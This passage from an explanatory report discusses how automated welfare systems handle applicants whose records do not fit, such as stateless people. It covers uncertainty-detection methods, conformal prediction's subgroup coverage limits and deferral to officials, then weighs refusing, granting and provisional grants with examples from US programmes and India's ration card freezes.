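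A further problem with welfare records is that a person can be unfamiliar to the model and still fit a category. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, studied this in tables of data, using models that predict from labelled examples supplied with each question. On one dataset of gestures, typical confidence was 98 per cent for known categories from familiar sources, 76 per cent for a category the model had never seen, and 51 per cent for known categories from new sources. A detector that flagged the least confident predictions first would therefore have flagged known categories from new sources before the unseen category.

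In the food aid programme, the model might rate a citizen from a newly added village as more unusual than a stateless woman from a familiar one. Ordinary testing hides this error because randomly splitting old files puts people from the same villages in both the training examples and the test. When Wu and colleagues instead tested eight detectors on known categories from new sources, the detectors' scores fell by 5 to 16 points out of 100.

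Their remedy is to remove one group of sources at a time from the examples and record how strange its ordinary members then look. The detector uses those results as its standard for what is normal in a newcomer. This method did better than 16 existing detectors across 14 tables. The theory behind it treats new and old groups as if they came from the same random draw, which is doubtful for a community the register has never covered.

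### Conformal prediction and what a 90 per cent guarantee covers

Conformal prediction returns a list of possible categories instead of a single answer, with a guarantee about how often the list includes the true one. Suppose the food aid programme sets aside 999 old files whose true categories officials have verified. The method then works as follows:

1. For each file, compute 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true category.
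2. Sort these scores from lowest to highest and take the 900th, because (999 + 1) × 0.9 = 900. Suppose it is 0.7.
3. For a new applicant, list every category whose score would be 0.7 or less, which means a probability of at least 30 per cent.

If the list has one category, the software can proceed. Otherwise, an official decides. With *n* files and an accepted error rate of α, the threshold is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.

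The guarantee holds however inaccurate the model is, as long as the new file comes from the same population as the old ones. More exactly, the files must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new applicant's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 90 per cent chance of falling in the first 900.

In conformal prediction, coverage means the share of lists that include the true category. Imagine that the programme uses these lists for 10,000 applicants, 200 of whom belong to a small border community with unusual papers:

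| | Applicants | List includes the true category | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border community | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Everyone else | 9,800 | 8,900 | 90.8% |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% |

The programme can truthfully report 90 per cent coverage even though its lists are wrong for half of the border community. The lists could be wrong for all 200 people in that community, as long as they were right for 9,000 of the others. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound which implies that a group making up a share π of the population is guaranteed coverage of only 1 − α/π. With α = 0.1, as here, the guarantee is 80 per cent for a group that makes up half the population and zero for any group smaller than a tenth.

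The usual fix is to set a separate threshold for each group. A 90 per cent guarantee then needs at least nine verified files from the group, because with fewer the method has to list every category. About 20 of the programme's 999 files would come from the border community, which is enough for the guarantee, but the threshold would depend heavily on which files those were.

Setting a separate threshold for each group has disappointed in practice. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, predicted the answers of 4,591 Americans to a question about AI, dividing them into 12 groups by race and education. Coverage was 90.5 per cent overall but 86.7 per cent for college-educated Black respondents. Separate thresholds raised that group's coverage to 92.5 per cent, but the average gap between the best- and worst-covered groups grew from 13.5 points to 14.7. Blending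 each group's threshold with the overall one reduced the gap only to 13.3 points.

Zhong and colleagues had more success with forecasts for Alzheimer's patients. In 57 of the 68 combinations they checked, standard methods missed the coverage target for high-risk groups. Some groups were too small, while in others the model's errors were unusually large, which more data would not fix. By pooling data, setting separate thresholds and never letting a group's forecast range be narrower than the general one, they met the target for nearly every high-risk group. But they knew which patients belonged to each group. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) showed that no useful method can guarantee coverage for every possible subgroup without further assumptions about the data, so designers have to decide in advance which groups they want to protect.

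A list also cannot include a category that the model has never seen. If one applicant in five belongs to an unseen category, coverage cannot exceed 80 per cent. In *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) add a "joker" to the list when the case may belong to a new category. They estimate how often new categories appear from the number of categories that have appeared only rarely so far. The joker restores the overall guarantee if the existing labels are right. But if clerks have recorded stateless people under neighbouring countries, the data will contain no sign that a category is missing.

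Equal coverage may not lead to equally good decisions, either. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) describe randomised trials in which 600 people classified photos, biographies or voice recordings, most of them with the help of such lists. In all three tasks, lists designed to give groups equal coverage made the benefit more unequal between groups than ordinary lists did. To cover a difficult group, the method has to give it longer lists, which are less helpful. An official who sees "national, foreign with permit, foreign without permit" beside Nasra's name, for example, learns nothing about her case. A follow-up by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), *Beyond Procedure*, used language models in place of most human participants and also found that equal list lengths were associated with fairer results.

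### Learning to defer

A model that abstains does not take into account whether the official who receives the case will do any better. Learning to defer does, by training the model together with a rule for handing cases over. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the approach to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020. If all errors cost the same and an official's time is free, the best rule is to defer when

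chance that the official is right > chance that the model is right

Giving each case to the model or the official, whichever is more likely to be right, produces the highest overall accuracy they can reach by dividing the cases, if both chances of being right are known. Estimating the official's chance requires past decisions whose correct answers are known. These are scarce for stateless people, and the officials who made them may have lacked the training to judge nationality. If officials are right in about 40 per cent of such cases and the model in about 50 per cent, the rule leaves the cases with the model. Neither is accurate enough to decide them, and it would take a better-trained official to improve on either.

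Recent versions of learning to defer do not necessarily address fairness. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) acknowledges that its method has no explicit fairness constraint and a badly chosen setting could defer too few cases. It also notes that the pattern of deferrals can reveal demographic information. For example, if a programme sends mostly stateless people to one desk, anyone in the queue can guess their status.

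### Checking the fields first

All of these methods try to infer from a file that something is wrong. Often the problem is already recorded there, and a plain rule can find it before any model runs. Hendrickx and colleagues call this general design a separated rejector, a filter that decides which cases reach the classifier. It works with any classifier and makes it clear why a case was held back, but it does not use the classifier's output, so it cannot detect cases where the classifier has low confidence.

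For the food aid programme, the list could start with these rules:

| Hold the file if | Whom it would catch | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality is blank, "none", "unknown" or "not yet checked" | Nasra, if the clerk left the field blank | Misses her if the clerk picked a country |
| Nationality is foreign, but no evidence is recorded | Nasra, if the clerk guessed from her accent | Misses guesses that cite a worthless document |
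| The person has a citizen's birth certificate and a refugee record | Kenyans who registered as refugees during a drought | Misses citizens with no birth certificate |
| Two registers give different birth years | People whose age a clerk estimated | May flag thousands of harmless differences |

If clerks left the nationality field blank for 120 of the 200 stateless applicants in the earlier example, the first rule would find all 120 without any training data. The detector, with the error rates that Li and colleagues measured, would find fewer than 80. The rule would also hold every citizen with a blank field, so the number of citizens it delays depends on how complete the records are. A badly chosen rule can hold up millions of people, as happened in West Bengal.

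The case for starting with rules rests more on this kind of reasoning than on direct tests. Most of the experiments above used photos, survey answers or medical data, so their error rates may not carry over to welfare files. A programme can measure the error rates on its own files by having officials check a random sample by hand, then counting how many misfit cases each method caught and how many ordinary ones it delayed. The sample should include files that no method flagged, since Nasra's will be among them if a clerk entered the wrong country and cited a document to support the entry.

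## Choosing the default: refuse, grant, or grant for now and check

The food aid programme has to decide whether Nasra gets food while an official holds her file. It also has to decide what happens if the official never finds an answer, because some people will never obtain a birth certificate or a ruling on their nationality. If nobody makes these decisions, the software will probably refuse her because of the blank in her record.

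### The case for refusing

Computer security engineers refuse by default. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder explained why in their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which called the principle "fail-safe defaults". A system should deny access to a file unless someone has explicitly permitted it. Under this rule, a designer's error usually locks out a legitimate user, who complains, so someone soon fixes the mistake. If the system instead admits everyone not on a list of banned users, an error may let in an intruder, and nobody may notice because everything seems to work.

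Fraud is a more direct reason to refuse. In 2020 the United States expanded unemployment benefits and at first let many claimants certify their own eligibility. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated in 2023 that fraud took $100 billion to $135 billion from unemployment programmes during the pandemic, or 11 to 15 per cent of the benefits paid. Criminals used stolen identities to file claims in bulk, and the government has recovered only a small part of the money.

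A wrong grant can also take a place from someone entitled to it. India limits how many people in each state can receive subsidised grain. According to News Arena India's *Govt may issue nearly 3 crore more ration cards* (2026), the food minister, Pralhad Joshi, said in June that removing 22.1 million ineligible people had made room for nearly 30 million more cards. Joshi said the aim was to get grain to people in need, not to save money.

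Defenders of strict checks add that voters may stop supporting a programme if they think anyone can claim from it, which would hurt the people it serves. This effect is hard to measure and probably depends on news coverage as much as on the real error rate.

Finally, some wrong grants cannot be undone. Under US law, a gun dealer may generally complete a sale if the FBI has not finished the background check within three business days. In 2015 a man whose record should have stopped the sale bought a pistol this way and murdered nine people at a church in Charleston.

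### The case for granting

People who qualify for food aid are, almost by definition, those most harmed by waiting for it. Back payments can cover a debt, but they can't undo a month of hunger. In Jharkhand, entitled households went without grain just because two records weren't linked.

Refusals also fall mostly on people who are already badly off, because getting papers takes money and time. The Wire's *Mandatory E-KYC Drive Sparks Panic Among Ration Card Holders, Activists Demand Halt* reported that migrant workers spent thousands of rupees travelling to their villages during a 2024 verification drive in India because they feared losing their ration cards.

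Some economists reply that a hurdle can be useful, because people who need help least will not bother to clear it. In an experiment in 400 Indonesian villages, Vivi Alatas and colleagues found that requiring people to apply for a cash benefit, instead of screening households automatically, directed the money to poorer families. But in the United States, Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li found that when Social Security offices closed, the number of people on disability benefits in the surrounding areas fell by 16 per cent, with some of the largest effects among people with little education. A hurdle works better as a filter when everyone can clear it by giving up some time, and Nasra cannot produce a birth certificate however long she queues.

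The claimant is also in a weaker position than the state, which keeps the registers and decides what counts as proof. She may not know which field is blank. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state must hold a hearing before it stops someone's welfare payments, partly because an eligible person could otherwise lose the means to live while waiting for a decision. But that ruling covers people who already receive a benefit, and Nasra is applying for the first time.

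### Where the security principle stops working

Saltzer and Schroeder's argument depends on people noticing wrong refusals. An employee who cannot open a file will call the IT department within minutes. Nasra may assume that the clerk is right, and a wrong refusal is harder to trace than a wrong payment. In benefits, then, the unnoticed mistake is often the refusal, so the same reasoning favours granting. Fraud with stolen identities is an exception, since the payments look normal until a victim finds out.

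A computer's access list also differs from the food aid register because it creates permissions. A user who is not on the list does not have permission, even if an administrator meant to add her. Nasra's entitlement comes from the law, and the register is only evidence of it.

The possible loss also differs in size. An intruder may copy a whole database in one visit, while someone who isn't entitled to food aid takes one ration a month until someone finds out. The difference shrinks if one criminal can file thousands of claims online.

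The principle still suits the programme's own computers, where no one should be able to edit a record or redirect a household's payments to a new bank account without explicit permission. The programme can enforce this rule strictly and still give Nasra her ration.

### A threshold for granting

The choice between granting and refusing depends on how likely the applicant is to be entitled and on how much harm each mistake does. Let *p* be the probability that she is entitled, C_I the cost of a wrong grant (an inclusion error) and C_E the cost of a wrong refusal (an exclusion error). Granting costs (1 − *p*) × C_I on average, and refusing costs *p* × C_E. Granting is better when

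(1 − *p*) × C_I < *p* × C_E

which rearranges to

*p* > C_I ÷ (C_I + C_E)

If a wrong grant does 20 units of harm and a wrong refusal does 100, the programme should feed anyone whose chance of being entitled is above 20 ÷ 120, or one in six, even if that person probably isn't entitled.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out how an existing rule weighs the two kinds of error. An office that grants only when it is 95 per cent sure is acting as if a wrong grant did 19 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. That ratio may be reasonable for a gun licence, but few people would defend it for a bag of rice.

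Suppose 1,000 people apply without papers, and 900 of them are entitled. Refusing all of them gives a loss of 900 × 100 = 90,000, while granting all 1,000 applications gives a loss of 100 × 20 = 2,000. If the number of entitled people stays at 900, granting is better until more than 4,500 unentitled people apply, when only one applicant in six is entitled.

A programme rarely knows *p* exactly, but it only needs to know whether *p* is above or below the threshold. In most places, most people without papers are citizens, so *p* will often be well above one in six for a benefit that citizens can claim. It could be much lower near a border where many recent arrivals have no right to the benefit. Checking a random sample of cases thoroughly would give a better estimate than a clerk's impression.

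If the number of places is fixed and entitled people are waiting, however, granting a place to one person means refusing another. If their needs are equal, the place should go to whoever is more likely to be entitled. Under that rule, Nasra would wait behind everyone who has papers. Joshi's argument is therefore strongest where a programme is full, although raising the limit would also help.

### Who sets the costs

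The costs of 20 and 100 are invented. Engineers can't find the real costs in the data, because they depend on how much a society values an entitled person's meal compared with public money. A legislature normally makes that political judgement, sometimes by writing a standard of proof into the law. If the law leaves the matter open, a programmer may make the judgement without realising it.

Officials also respond to the costs they bear. From October 2027, US states with a payment error rate of 6 per cent or more in SNAP, the federal food assistance programme, will generally have to pay 5 to 15 per cent of the benefits themselves. The rate counts overpayments and underpayments to people in the programme but not wrongful refusals, which the government tracks in a separate measure that carries no such penalty. A state that wants to save money therefore has a reason to ask for more documents,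 even if that turns away people who are entitled to benefits.

Non-citizens and stateless people usually cannot vote, so the politicians who set the costs have little electoral reason to count their losses in full.

### How fraud responds to the rule

The example held the number of unentitled applicants fixed, but more of them may apply once they learn that the programme grants claims without proof. If one person could file claims in 5,000 stolen names, the total would pass 4,500 in an afternoon. A programme can prevent this without asking for birth certificates by requiring people to collect food in person or by checking that nobody enrols twice.

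Random inspections deter smaller-scale fraud. If the benefit is worth 20 to a dishonest applicant, the penalty is 80 and the chance of being caught is *d*, the expected gain from cheating is

(1 − *d*) × 20 − *d* × 80 = 20 − 100*d*

This falls to zero when *d* is 20 per cent, so inspecting one case in five would deter someone who reasons this way, provided inspectors can recognise a false claim. But harsh penalties may also frighten off an entitled person who has a guessed birth year in her record and fears that an official will call it a lie, so the penalty should apply only to deliberate deception.

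### What a provisional grant adds

A provisional grant is a limited or temporary grant made while someone checks the case. Entitled people do not have to wait, as they would if the check came first. Suppose a month's wait does 10 units of harm to an entitled person, and giving a month's food to an unentitled person does 4 units of harm to the programme. Giving food during the check is then better if *p*, the probability that the person is entitled, is above 4 ÷ (10 + 4), or about 29 per cent.

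Whether to check at all is a separate question. Suppose each check costs 2 and catches every unentitled person within a month, but wrongly rejects 5 per cent of entitled people. For people who lack the usual papers, suppose that the same check wrongly rejects 30 per cent. The total costs for 1,000 applicants are:

| Default | 900 entitled, 100 not | 500 entitled, 500 not |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 90,000 | 50,000 |
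| Grant to everyone | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Grant for now, check wrongly rejects 5% | 6,900 | 6,500 |
| Grant for now, check wrongly rejects 30% | 29,400 | 19,000 |

When half the applicants are unentitled, the provisional grant with the accurate check does the least harm. When nine in ten are entitled, checking everyone does more harm than it prevents. With the inaccurate check, granting outright is better in both groups, because most of the harm comes from entitled people losing their food at the end of the month. A provisional grant helps Nasra only briefly if the programme then asks for the birth certificate she never had. If the check is inconclusive, the official should apply the threshold again using whatever the check found, instead of treating the deadline as proof against her.

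### Food first, papers later

SNAP has used provisional grants for decades. An office normally has up to 30 days to decide an application, but it must provide benefits within seven days if a household has less than $150 in monthly income and no more than $100 in cash and savings, or if the household's rent and utility bills exceed its income and savings combined.

The office has to verify the applicant's identity first but can postpone other checks that would cause delay. It cannot insist on one particular document. If the applicant has no papers, someone who knows her can confirm who she is. The household gets one or two months of benefits, depending on when in the month it applied, and must supply the missing evidence before it gets more. If it doesn't, it cannot use the fast route again until it supplies the evidence or qualifies through the ordinary process.

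It is unclear how many mistakes this causes. In the 2024 fiscal year, SNAP's payment error rate was 10.9 per cent, of which 9.3 points were overpayments. That figure covers the whole programme and includes honest mistakes by households and offices. It does not show whether people who received food before verification were more likely to be ineligible.

### Provisional health cover

Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, offers another kind of provisional grant, called presumptive eligibility. A qualified hospital can enroll a patient on the spot after asking a few questions about income and household. Coverage usually lasts until the end of the following month, or until the state decides on a full application if the patient files one by then. If she turns out not to qualify, she does not have to repay the cost of her care. States can disqualify hospitals whose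 patients too rarely file full applications or prove eligible, which discourages careless use.

Another Medicaid rule is closer to Nasra's problem. If an applicant declares that she is a citizen or has a qualifying immigration status, and meets the other conditions, the state must cover her for a 90-day "reasonable opportunity period" while it verifies the declaration. The state can extend the period for an immigrant who is making a good-faith effort to get her papers.

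Congress had taken a stricter approach in 2006, when it began requiring most citizens on Medicaid to document their citizenship. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2007 that enrolment had fallen in 22 of 44 states because of the requirement. Most of those states attributed the fall to delayed or lost cover for people who appeared to be eligible citizens. This evidence comes from state officials' reports rather than an experiment, but it fits the pattern that requiring papers mainly excludes a country's own nationals.

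### Ballots that wait in an envelope

A vote needs a different arrangement, because officials cannot remove a ballot once they have mixed it with the others. Since 2002, US law has generally let a person whose name is missing from the roll sign a statement that she is eligible and cast a provisional ballot. Officials keep it separate and count it only if they confirm that she was eligible. They grant nothing until the check is complete, but they preserve her chance to vote in that election. When Missouri suspended flagged voters before investigating them, those voters had no such protection until the state restored their registrations.

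In 2016 Americans cast about 2.5 million provisional ballots, and officials counted 71 per cent of them in full or in part. Without the procedure, some of those voters would have gone home without voting, though fewer than the figure suggests, because some states also use provisional ballots for ordinary changes such as a new address. Officials most often rejected a ballot because the voter was not registered. If officials wrongly removed someone from the roll, checking the same roll again will only repeat the mistake.

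### India's freeze on unused ration cards

India planned to take the opposite approach in October 2026 and withhold food first. The central government would disable 15.8 million inactive ration cards, then give holders three months to reactivate them through e-KYC, an electronic identity check, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre to disable 15.8 million ‘inactive’ ration cards from October* (2026). E-KYC usually means matching a fingerprint scan against Aadhaar. A card counted as inactive if nobody had used it to collect grain for six months.

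Newspapers disagree about whether the 15.8 million refers to ration cards or people, and one card can cover a whole family. Madhyamam (2026), a Malayalam-language newspaper, gives it as the number of beneficiaries. The freeze affects almost 8 per cent of the 205.8 million active cards that the government reported in July (Kashmir Life, *Jammu Kashmir Has 16.58 Lakh Active Ration Cards*, 2026) if the figure is for cards, or about 2 per cent of the people in the system if it is for people.

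The government wants to find people who got a ration card for something other than food. Kerala Kaumudi's *17.85 lakh ration cardholders in Kerala may stop receiving food grains* (2026) mentions people who use their cards to get benefits such as public health insurance but never buy rations. It is reasonable to suspect this when nobody has used a card for half a year. But cardholders may also stop coming because they have moved for work or fallen ill, or because the scanner kept rejecting their fingerprints, in which case the system would be using its own failure as evidence against them.

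Little or no grain is issued on a ration card that nobody uses, unless a dealer is secretly selling its share. Freezing the card therefore saves little until the holder comes back, perhaps because she has lost her job and needs the food. A simpler default would be to leave the card active and verify her identity when she next visits the shop. If verification fails, the dealer could give her one month's grain while an official investigates.

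The order behind the freeze assigns most of the work to the government. The Tribune's *Centre mandates e-KYC for ration cards every 5 years* (2025) quotes it as requiring states to carry out "field verification" and complete e-KYC within three months. If officials visited every household, they could find a bedridden widow and restore her card. In Kerala, however, cardholders were advised to complete e-KYC themselves, and Kerala Kaumudi reported that officials could permanently cancel the cards of those who did not. By 23 October the state was asking for more time, according to Hindustan Times' *Keralam seeks extension of deadline for ration card e-KYC* (2026).

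Odisha, a state in eastern India, had tried a similar freeze in 2025. The Week's *Odisha to suspend ration cards of 20.58 lakh people* (2025) reported that the state's food minister planned to withhold rice for three months from 2.06 million people who had not completed e-KYC. He expected this to bring genuine beneficiaries to the shops, where staff would verify them and renew their cards. This could work for people who can reach a shop and have a readable fingerprint. The minister planned to deactivate the cards of everyone who did not turn up, although people may stay away because they are ill or never heard about the deadline.

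On 30 September 2026, the day before the freeze, Tamil Nadu told its officials to keep supplying food to every cardholder, including people who had not registered their fingerprints, according to Daily Thanthi (2026), a Tamil-language newspaper. By August, the state had already verified 95.86 per cent of the people on its priority cards (Telangana Today, 2026). Few of them still needed checking, so the state risked relatively little by feeding them in the meantime. It had run the checks alongside ordinary distribution since 2023, and its high rate shows that a government can verify most people without cutting off their food first.

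Delhi's ration card cancellations in July 2026 show the difference between having a reason to refuse and having no information. The city cancelled about 180,000 cards covering 745,000 people. The Pioneer's *Delhi govt cancels 1.79 lakh ration cards for violating eligibility criteria* (2026) reports that about 144,000 of those cards belonged to households that tax data placed above the income limit. The city cancelled more than 35,000 others, covering almost 98,000 people, because nobody had used them to collect grain for a year. Tax data can be wrong, but it is much stronger evidence about eligibility than uncollected grain, because income decides who qualifies.

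Indian states cancelled 24.9 million ration cards between 2020 and 2025, and the central government says it has received no complaints of wrongful deletion, according to Outlook India's *Government Deleted 2.49 Crore Ration Cards In Five Years* (2025). The lack of complaints is weak evidence that the deletions were correct, because in Jharkhand researchers found that most of the cancelled cards they examined belonged to real households.

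### Medicaid's new work rules

A US law passed in 2025 requires many adults on Medicaid to show that they work, study or volunteer for about 80 hours a month, or that they are exempt, for example because of illness. States must apply it by 1 January 2027. They first have to search the data they already hold, such as wage records and medical claims, which means many people will not have to do anything.

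If the data do not show whether a person meets the requirement or is exempt, the state sends her a notice and gives her 30 days to prove either one. After that, it can refuse her application or end her cover, though she may reapply at any time, according to CMS (2026), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid. The final default is therefore refusal, but someone already enrolled, unlike a new applicant, in effect gets a short provisional grant first, because her cover continues during the 30 days.

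States must now also review this group's eligibility at least every six months, whereas previously they could not review a person's eligibility more than once a year (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2026). A person whose work leaves no electronic record, such as a cleaner paid in cash, may have to find new evidence each time.

Nebraska launched its Medicaid work requirements early, in May 2026. The state can confirm about 74 per cent of people automatically, its Medicaid director said in Tradeoffs' *Meet the Man Launching Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early* (2026). If that rate applied to all of the roughly 70,000 people who received letters about the change, about 18,000 would have to send something in.

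Many of the people with no confirming data may well qualify. Arkansas ran an earlier version of the requirement in 2018, and more than 18,000 people lost cover. Benjamin Sommers and colleagues found in a survey that over 95 per cent of the people it targeted already met the requirement or should have been exempt. If the figure in Nebraska were 95 per cent, the state would confirm 74 of every 100 people automatically, and 21 of the remaining 26 would also qualify. That is about 81 per cent of those with no confirming data, far above a threshold of one in six. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two states and assumes that the automatic confirmations are right.

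Letters don't help people who never see them, and many people in Nebraska who were sent one were not also contacted by text or email. Families USA's *Nebraska's Rushed Implementation of Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements*, a critical account by an advocacy group, says that about half got no text message and fewer than 15 per cent got an email. Early losses were small. Axios' *Medicaid's work requirement crunch arrives* (2026) reports that about 200 people were due to lose cover in one week in early August, after the state had reviewed each case several times. But that number leaves out people who never apply. Grabenstein's *As states face stricter Medicaid work requirements, Nebraska is an early test* (2026) reports that an association of Nebraska health centres that usually enrols about 15 people a month enrolled none in May. One organisation's figures for one month are weak evidence,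 but an effect on applicants would first appear in enrolment figures like these.

The federal rule is more flexible about illness. From 2028, a state may accept a person's sworn statement that she is medically frail, but only once during her time in the programme. At her next renewal, the state must find the condition in its data or ask for documents, according to *Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026), a summary by NASDDDS, an association of state disability agencies. This provisional grant is sensible for someone who has no medical records because she could not afford a doctor. Once covered, she can see one, and the visit can produce the evidence she needs.

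States may also delay all refusals under the work requirement until 30 June 2027, which KFF's *Tracking Implementation of the 2025 Reconciliation Law* calls a "hold harmless" period. A state that used those months to compare its automatic results with people's actual circumstances could learn how often people with missing data are not working. CMS expects the requirement to reduce enrolment by about 2.3 million in the 2027 fiscal year, according to Mondaq's *CMS Issues Interim Final Rule Imposing Medicaid Work Requirements for Expansion Populations* (2026), but the projection does not show how many of those people would qualify.

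### Which default suits which service

The best default depends on what each mistake costs and whether anyone can reverse it. These are suggestions for cases where the system cannot tell whether a person is entitled:

| Service | Harm from a wrong refusal | Harm from a wrong grant | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | Death or lasting injury | Cost of treatment | Treat now and settle payment later |
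| Food | Hunger | Cost of the rations | Grant for now and check |
| Voting | No vote in that election | An unlawful vote that cannot be taken back | Accept a ballot but check before counting |
| Banking | No safe way to receive wages or aid | Fraud or money laundering | Open an account with low limits |
| Benefits limited by immigration status | Loss of support that the law provides | Public cost, and possible debt or legal trouble for the claimant | Grant for now if the law allows |

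Emergency care is the easiest case. In the United States, a 1986 law requires nearly all hospitals with emergency departments to examine anyone who comes in and stabilise those with an emergency, whatever their nationality or ability to pay. Staff therefore do not need to estimate the chance that a patient is entitled to care.

Banks face a different problem, since a criminal can move far more money through one account than a dishonest claimant can take in rations. Limits on the account reduce that risk. India lets people without the usual documents open a "small account" with a signed photograph. The holder can keep up to 50,000 rupees in it, deposit up to 100,000 a year and withdraw up to 10,000 a month. The account lasts for 12 months, and for another 12 if they show that they have applied for an accepted document. These limits are high enough for a small wage or benefit, but the deadline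 could cut off a stateless person who has no document to apply for.

Benefits limited by immigration status are the hardest case, because a wrong grant can hurt the person who receives it. The state may demand the money back, and in the United States, a non-citizen who falsely claims to be a citizen to get a benefit can face deportation. Nasra does not know her nationality, so a form that makes her swear to one puts her at risk even if she is honest. The form should ask for facts she does know, such as where she was born and where her mother came from, and leave the legal conclusion to an official. If she answers truthfully and the official later decides she did not qualify, the programme should not make her repay the cost of the food.

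## Building the route for exceptions: other evidence, human decisions and appeal

A provisional grant gives Nasra food for a month or two. In that time, someone has to decide whether she is entitled to it, using evidence the software could not handle, and she needs a way to appeal if that person gets it wrong.

### Telling her what failed

Nasra could have been stopped by the unreadable fingerprint, the missing birth record or the blank nationality field. Each problem needs a different remedy, so a message that "the application could not be processed" doesn't help her. A useful notice identifies the failed check and the missing fact, lists what she can bring instead of the usual paper, and gives a deadline and a place to get help. A clerk should also read it aloud in her language, in case she cannot read.

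The World Bank reports that offices often turn people away without giving a reason or mentioning any remedy. It recommends that officials record every finding of ineligibility, with reasons, and let the person see the full record. BEUC, a European consumer group, likewise argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people cannot challenge an automated decision if they don't know the reasons for it.

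Detailed notices may also help fraudsters work out what to fake. This is a reasonable concern with fraud scores, because knowing what triggers a flag helps someone avoid it. But a forger learns very little from being told that the office found no birth record. The office can name the fact in dispute and still keep secret how it detects forged papers.

The notice should also say that the food will continue during the check. If the office misses its deadline, the food should continue until the office decides, because otherwise Nasra would lose it over a delay she did not cause.

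### Evidence that can stand in for papers

UNHCR's *Handbook on Protection of Stateless Persons* lists evidence that can help establish a person's history, including school certificates, vaccination booklets, baptismal certificates, tenancy agreements, parents' identity papers and the sworn testimony of neighbours. Each can prove only some facts, and people can abuse any of them.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it goes wrong | A reasonable check |
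|---|---|---|---|
| School or clinic record | Childhood residence, rough age, parents' names | Staff guess a birth date, or sell a backdated entry | Compare it with the entries around it |
| Witnesses | Birthplace, parents, long residence | They sell testimony, repeat hearsay or pursue a feud | Ask each one separately how they know |
| Introducer | That she is who she says she is | He charges a fee or refuses people he dislikes | Offer a choice of introducers and count whom each one vouches for |
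| Her own sworn statement | Her history, and why she has no papers | She lies, or signs words she does not understand | Read it back to her and compare it with other evidence |

An old record is often better evidence than a new statement, because whoever wrote it had no reason to think about today's claim. Despite its errors, Nasra's clinic file is good evidence that she lived in the district as a child. It doesn't show her mother's nationality, so the official might look for the mother's voter card or an aunt who has papers.

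A second witness adds little if both witnesses rely on the same source. Suppose the official starts with even odds that Nasra was born in the village, and that a neighbour is four times as likely to say so if it is true as if it is false. One such statement raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. A second, independent statement raises them to 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent. But if both neighbours only know what Nasra's uncle told them, the second statement adds almost nothing. A statement from a midwife who attended the birth would be better evidence than statements from ten people who heard about it.

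An introducer is someone a programme authorises in advance to vouch for people without papers, such as a teacher or village official. India's Aadhaar identity programme had such a scheme. In 2015, the authority disclosed in reply to a freedom of information request that only about 219,000 of some 835 million numbers, or 0.03 per cent, had gone to people who enrolled through an introducer. Most applicants had other papers, so the figure does not prove that the scheme failed. But a programme cannot assume that people will find an exception route just because its rules provide one.

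Introducers also gain power over their neighbours. An introducer who can block a family's food can demand money or votes in return, and a village elder may refuse to vouch for a woman who left her husband. Heavy penalties for mistakes make this worse, because honest introducers then vouch only for people they know well. A programme can cap how many people each introducer vouches for, but a village's only teacher may have legitimate reasons to vouch for many.

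Some substitutes for missing documents fail because they require other papers, or money, that families don't have. The World Bank notes that officials often ask parents for their own ID cards before they will register a child's birth late, so children whose parents lack papers end up without them too. Some countries require a court judgment, which costs more than many families can pay. The Bank recommends accepting sworn statements about birthplace and parentage from respected members of the community, ideally at no cost.

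### Proving that no state claims her

The witnesses may convince the official that Nasra was born in the district and that her mother came from across the border. Her nationality would still depend on the law of both countries. Some governments have a statelessness determination procedure for such questions, usually designed for migrants. UNHCR's Handbook sets out how such a procedure should work, but governments do not have to follow it.

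It is hard for the applicant to prove that no state considers her its national. She could never collect letters from every government, so UNHCR limits the search to countries with which she has a relevant link, generally through birth, descent, marriage, adoption or long residence. Nasra has such links with two countries.

For each country, the examiner looks up the nationality law that applied at the time of the relevant event, such as Nasra's birth, and finds out how officials applied it in practice. The examiner may also ask the country's authorities. If they reply that she is not a national, the examiner must accept this even if they seem to have misread their own law, because the definition depends on whom a state actually considers its national. If they do not reply, the examiner must decide how much weight to give the silence. An examiner should never contact a government that the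 applicant says would persecute her, unless it is already certain that she does not qualify for protection as a refugee or on similar grounds.

The examiner judges Nasra's position as it stands on the day of the decision. If she has applied for citizenship and the application is still being processed, she is not yet a national.

UNHCR says the applicant and the authority share the burden of proof. Nasra must tell the truth and provide whatever evidence she can reasonably get, and the authority must find what it can, including foreign laws that she could hardly research herself. The examiner may reject someone who deliberately hides her identity, but must distinguish her from someone who has no evidence to give. UNHCR also warns against making much of small inconsistencies about events long ago, and against judging honesty from a person's manner, since years of discrimination can make anyone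 anxious or defensive.

The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence has to be. UNHCR recommends that applicants establish statelessness to a "reasonable degree", the standard it uses for refugees, because a high standard would defeat the purpose of the convention. England's Court of Appeal, however, held in 2018 that an applicant must show that she is more likely than not to be stateless. UNHCR's approach is easier to defend given the previous section's reasoning about the harm caused by errors, since a wrong rejection can leave someone without any legal status, while a government can withdraw a wrong recognition if better evidence appears.

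UNHCR advises governments to decide whether someone is stateless within six months, or within 12 in exceptional cases where another country is likely to reply about the person's nationality. People can't wait that long for food, so a food programme should ask only what its own rule requires. If lawful residence is enough, an official can approve the ration and leave the nationality field at "not yet checked".

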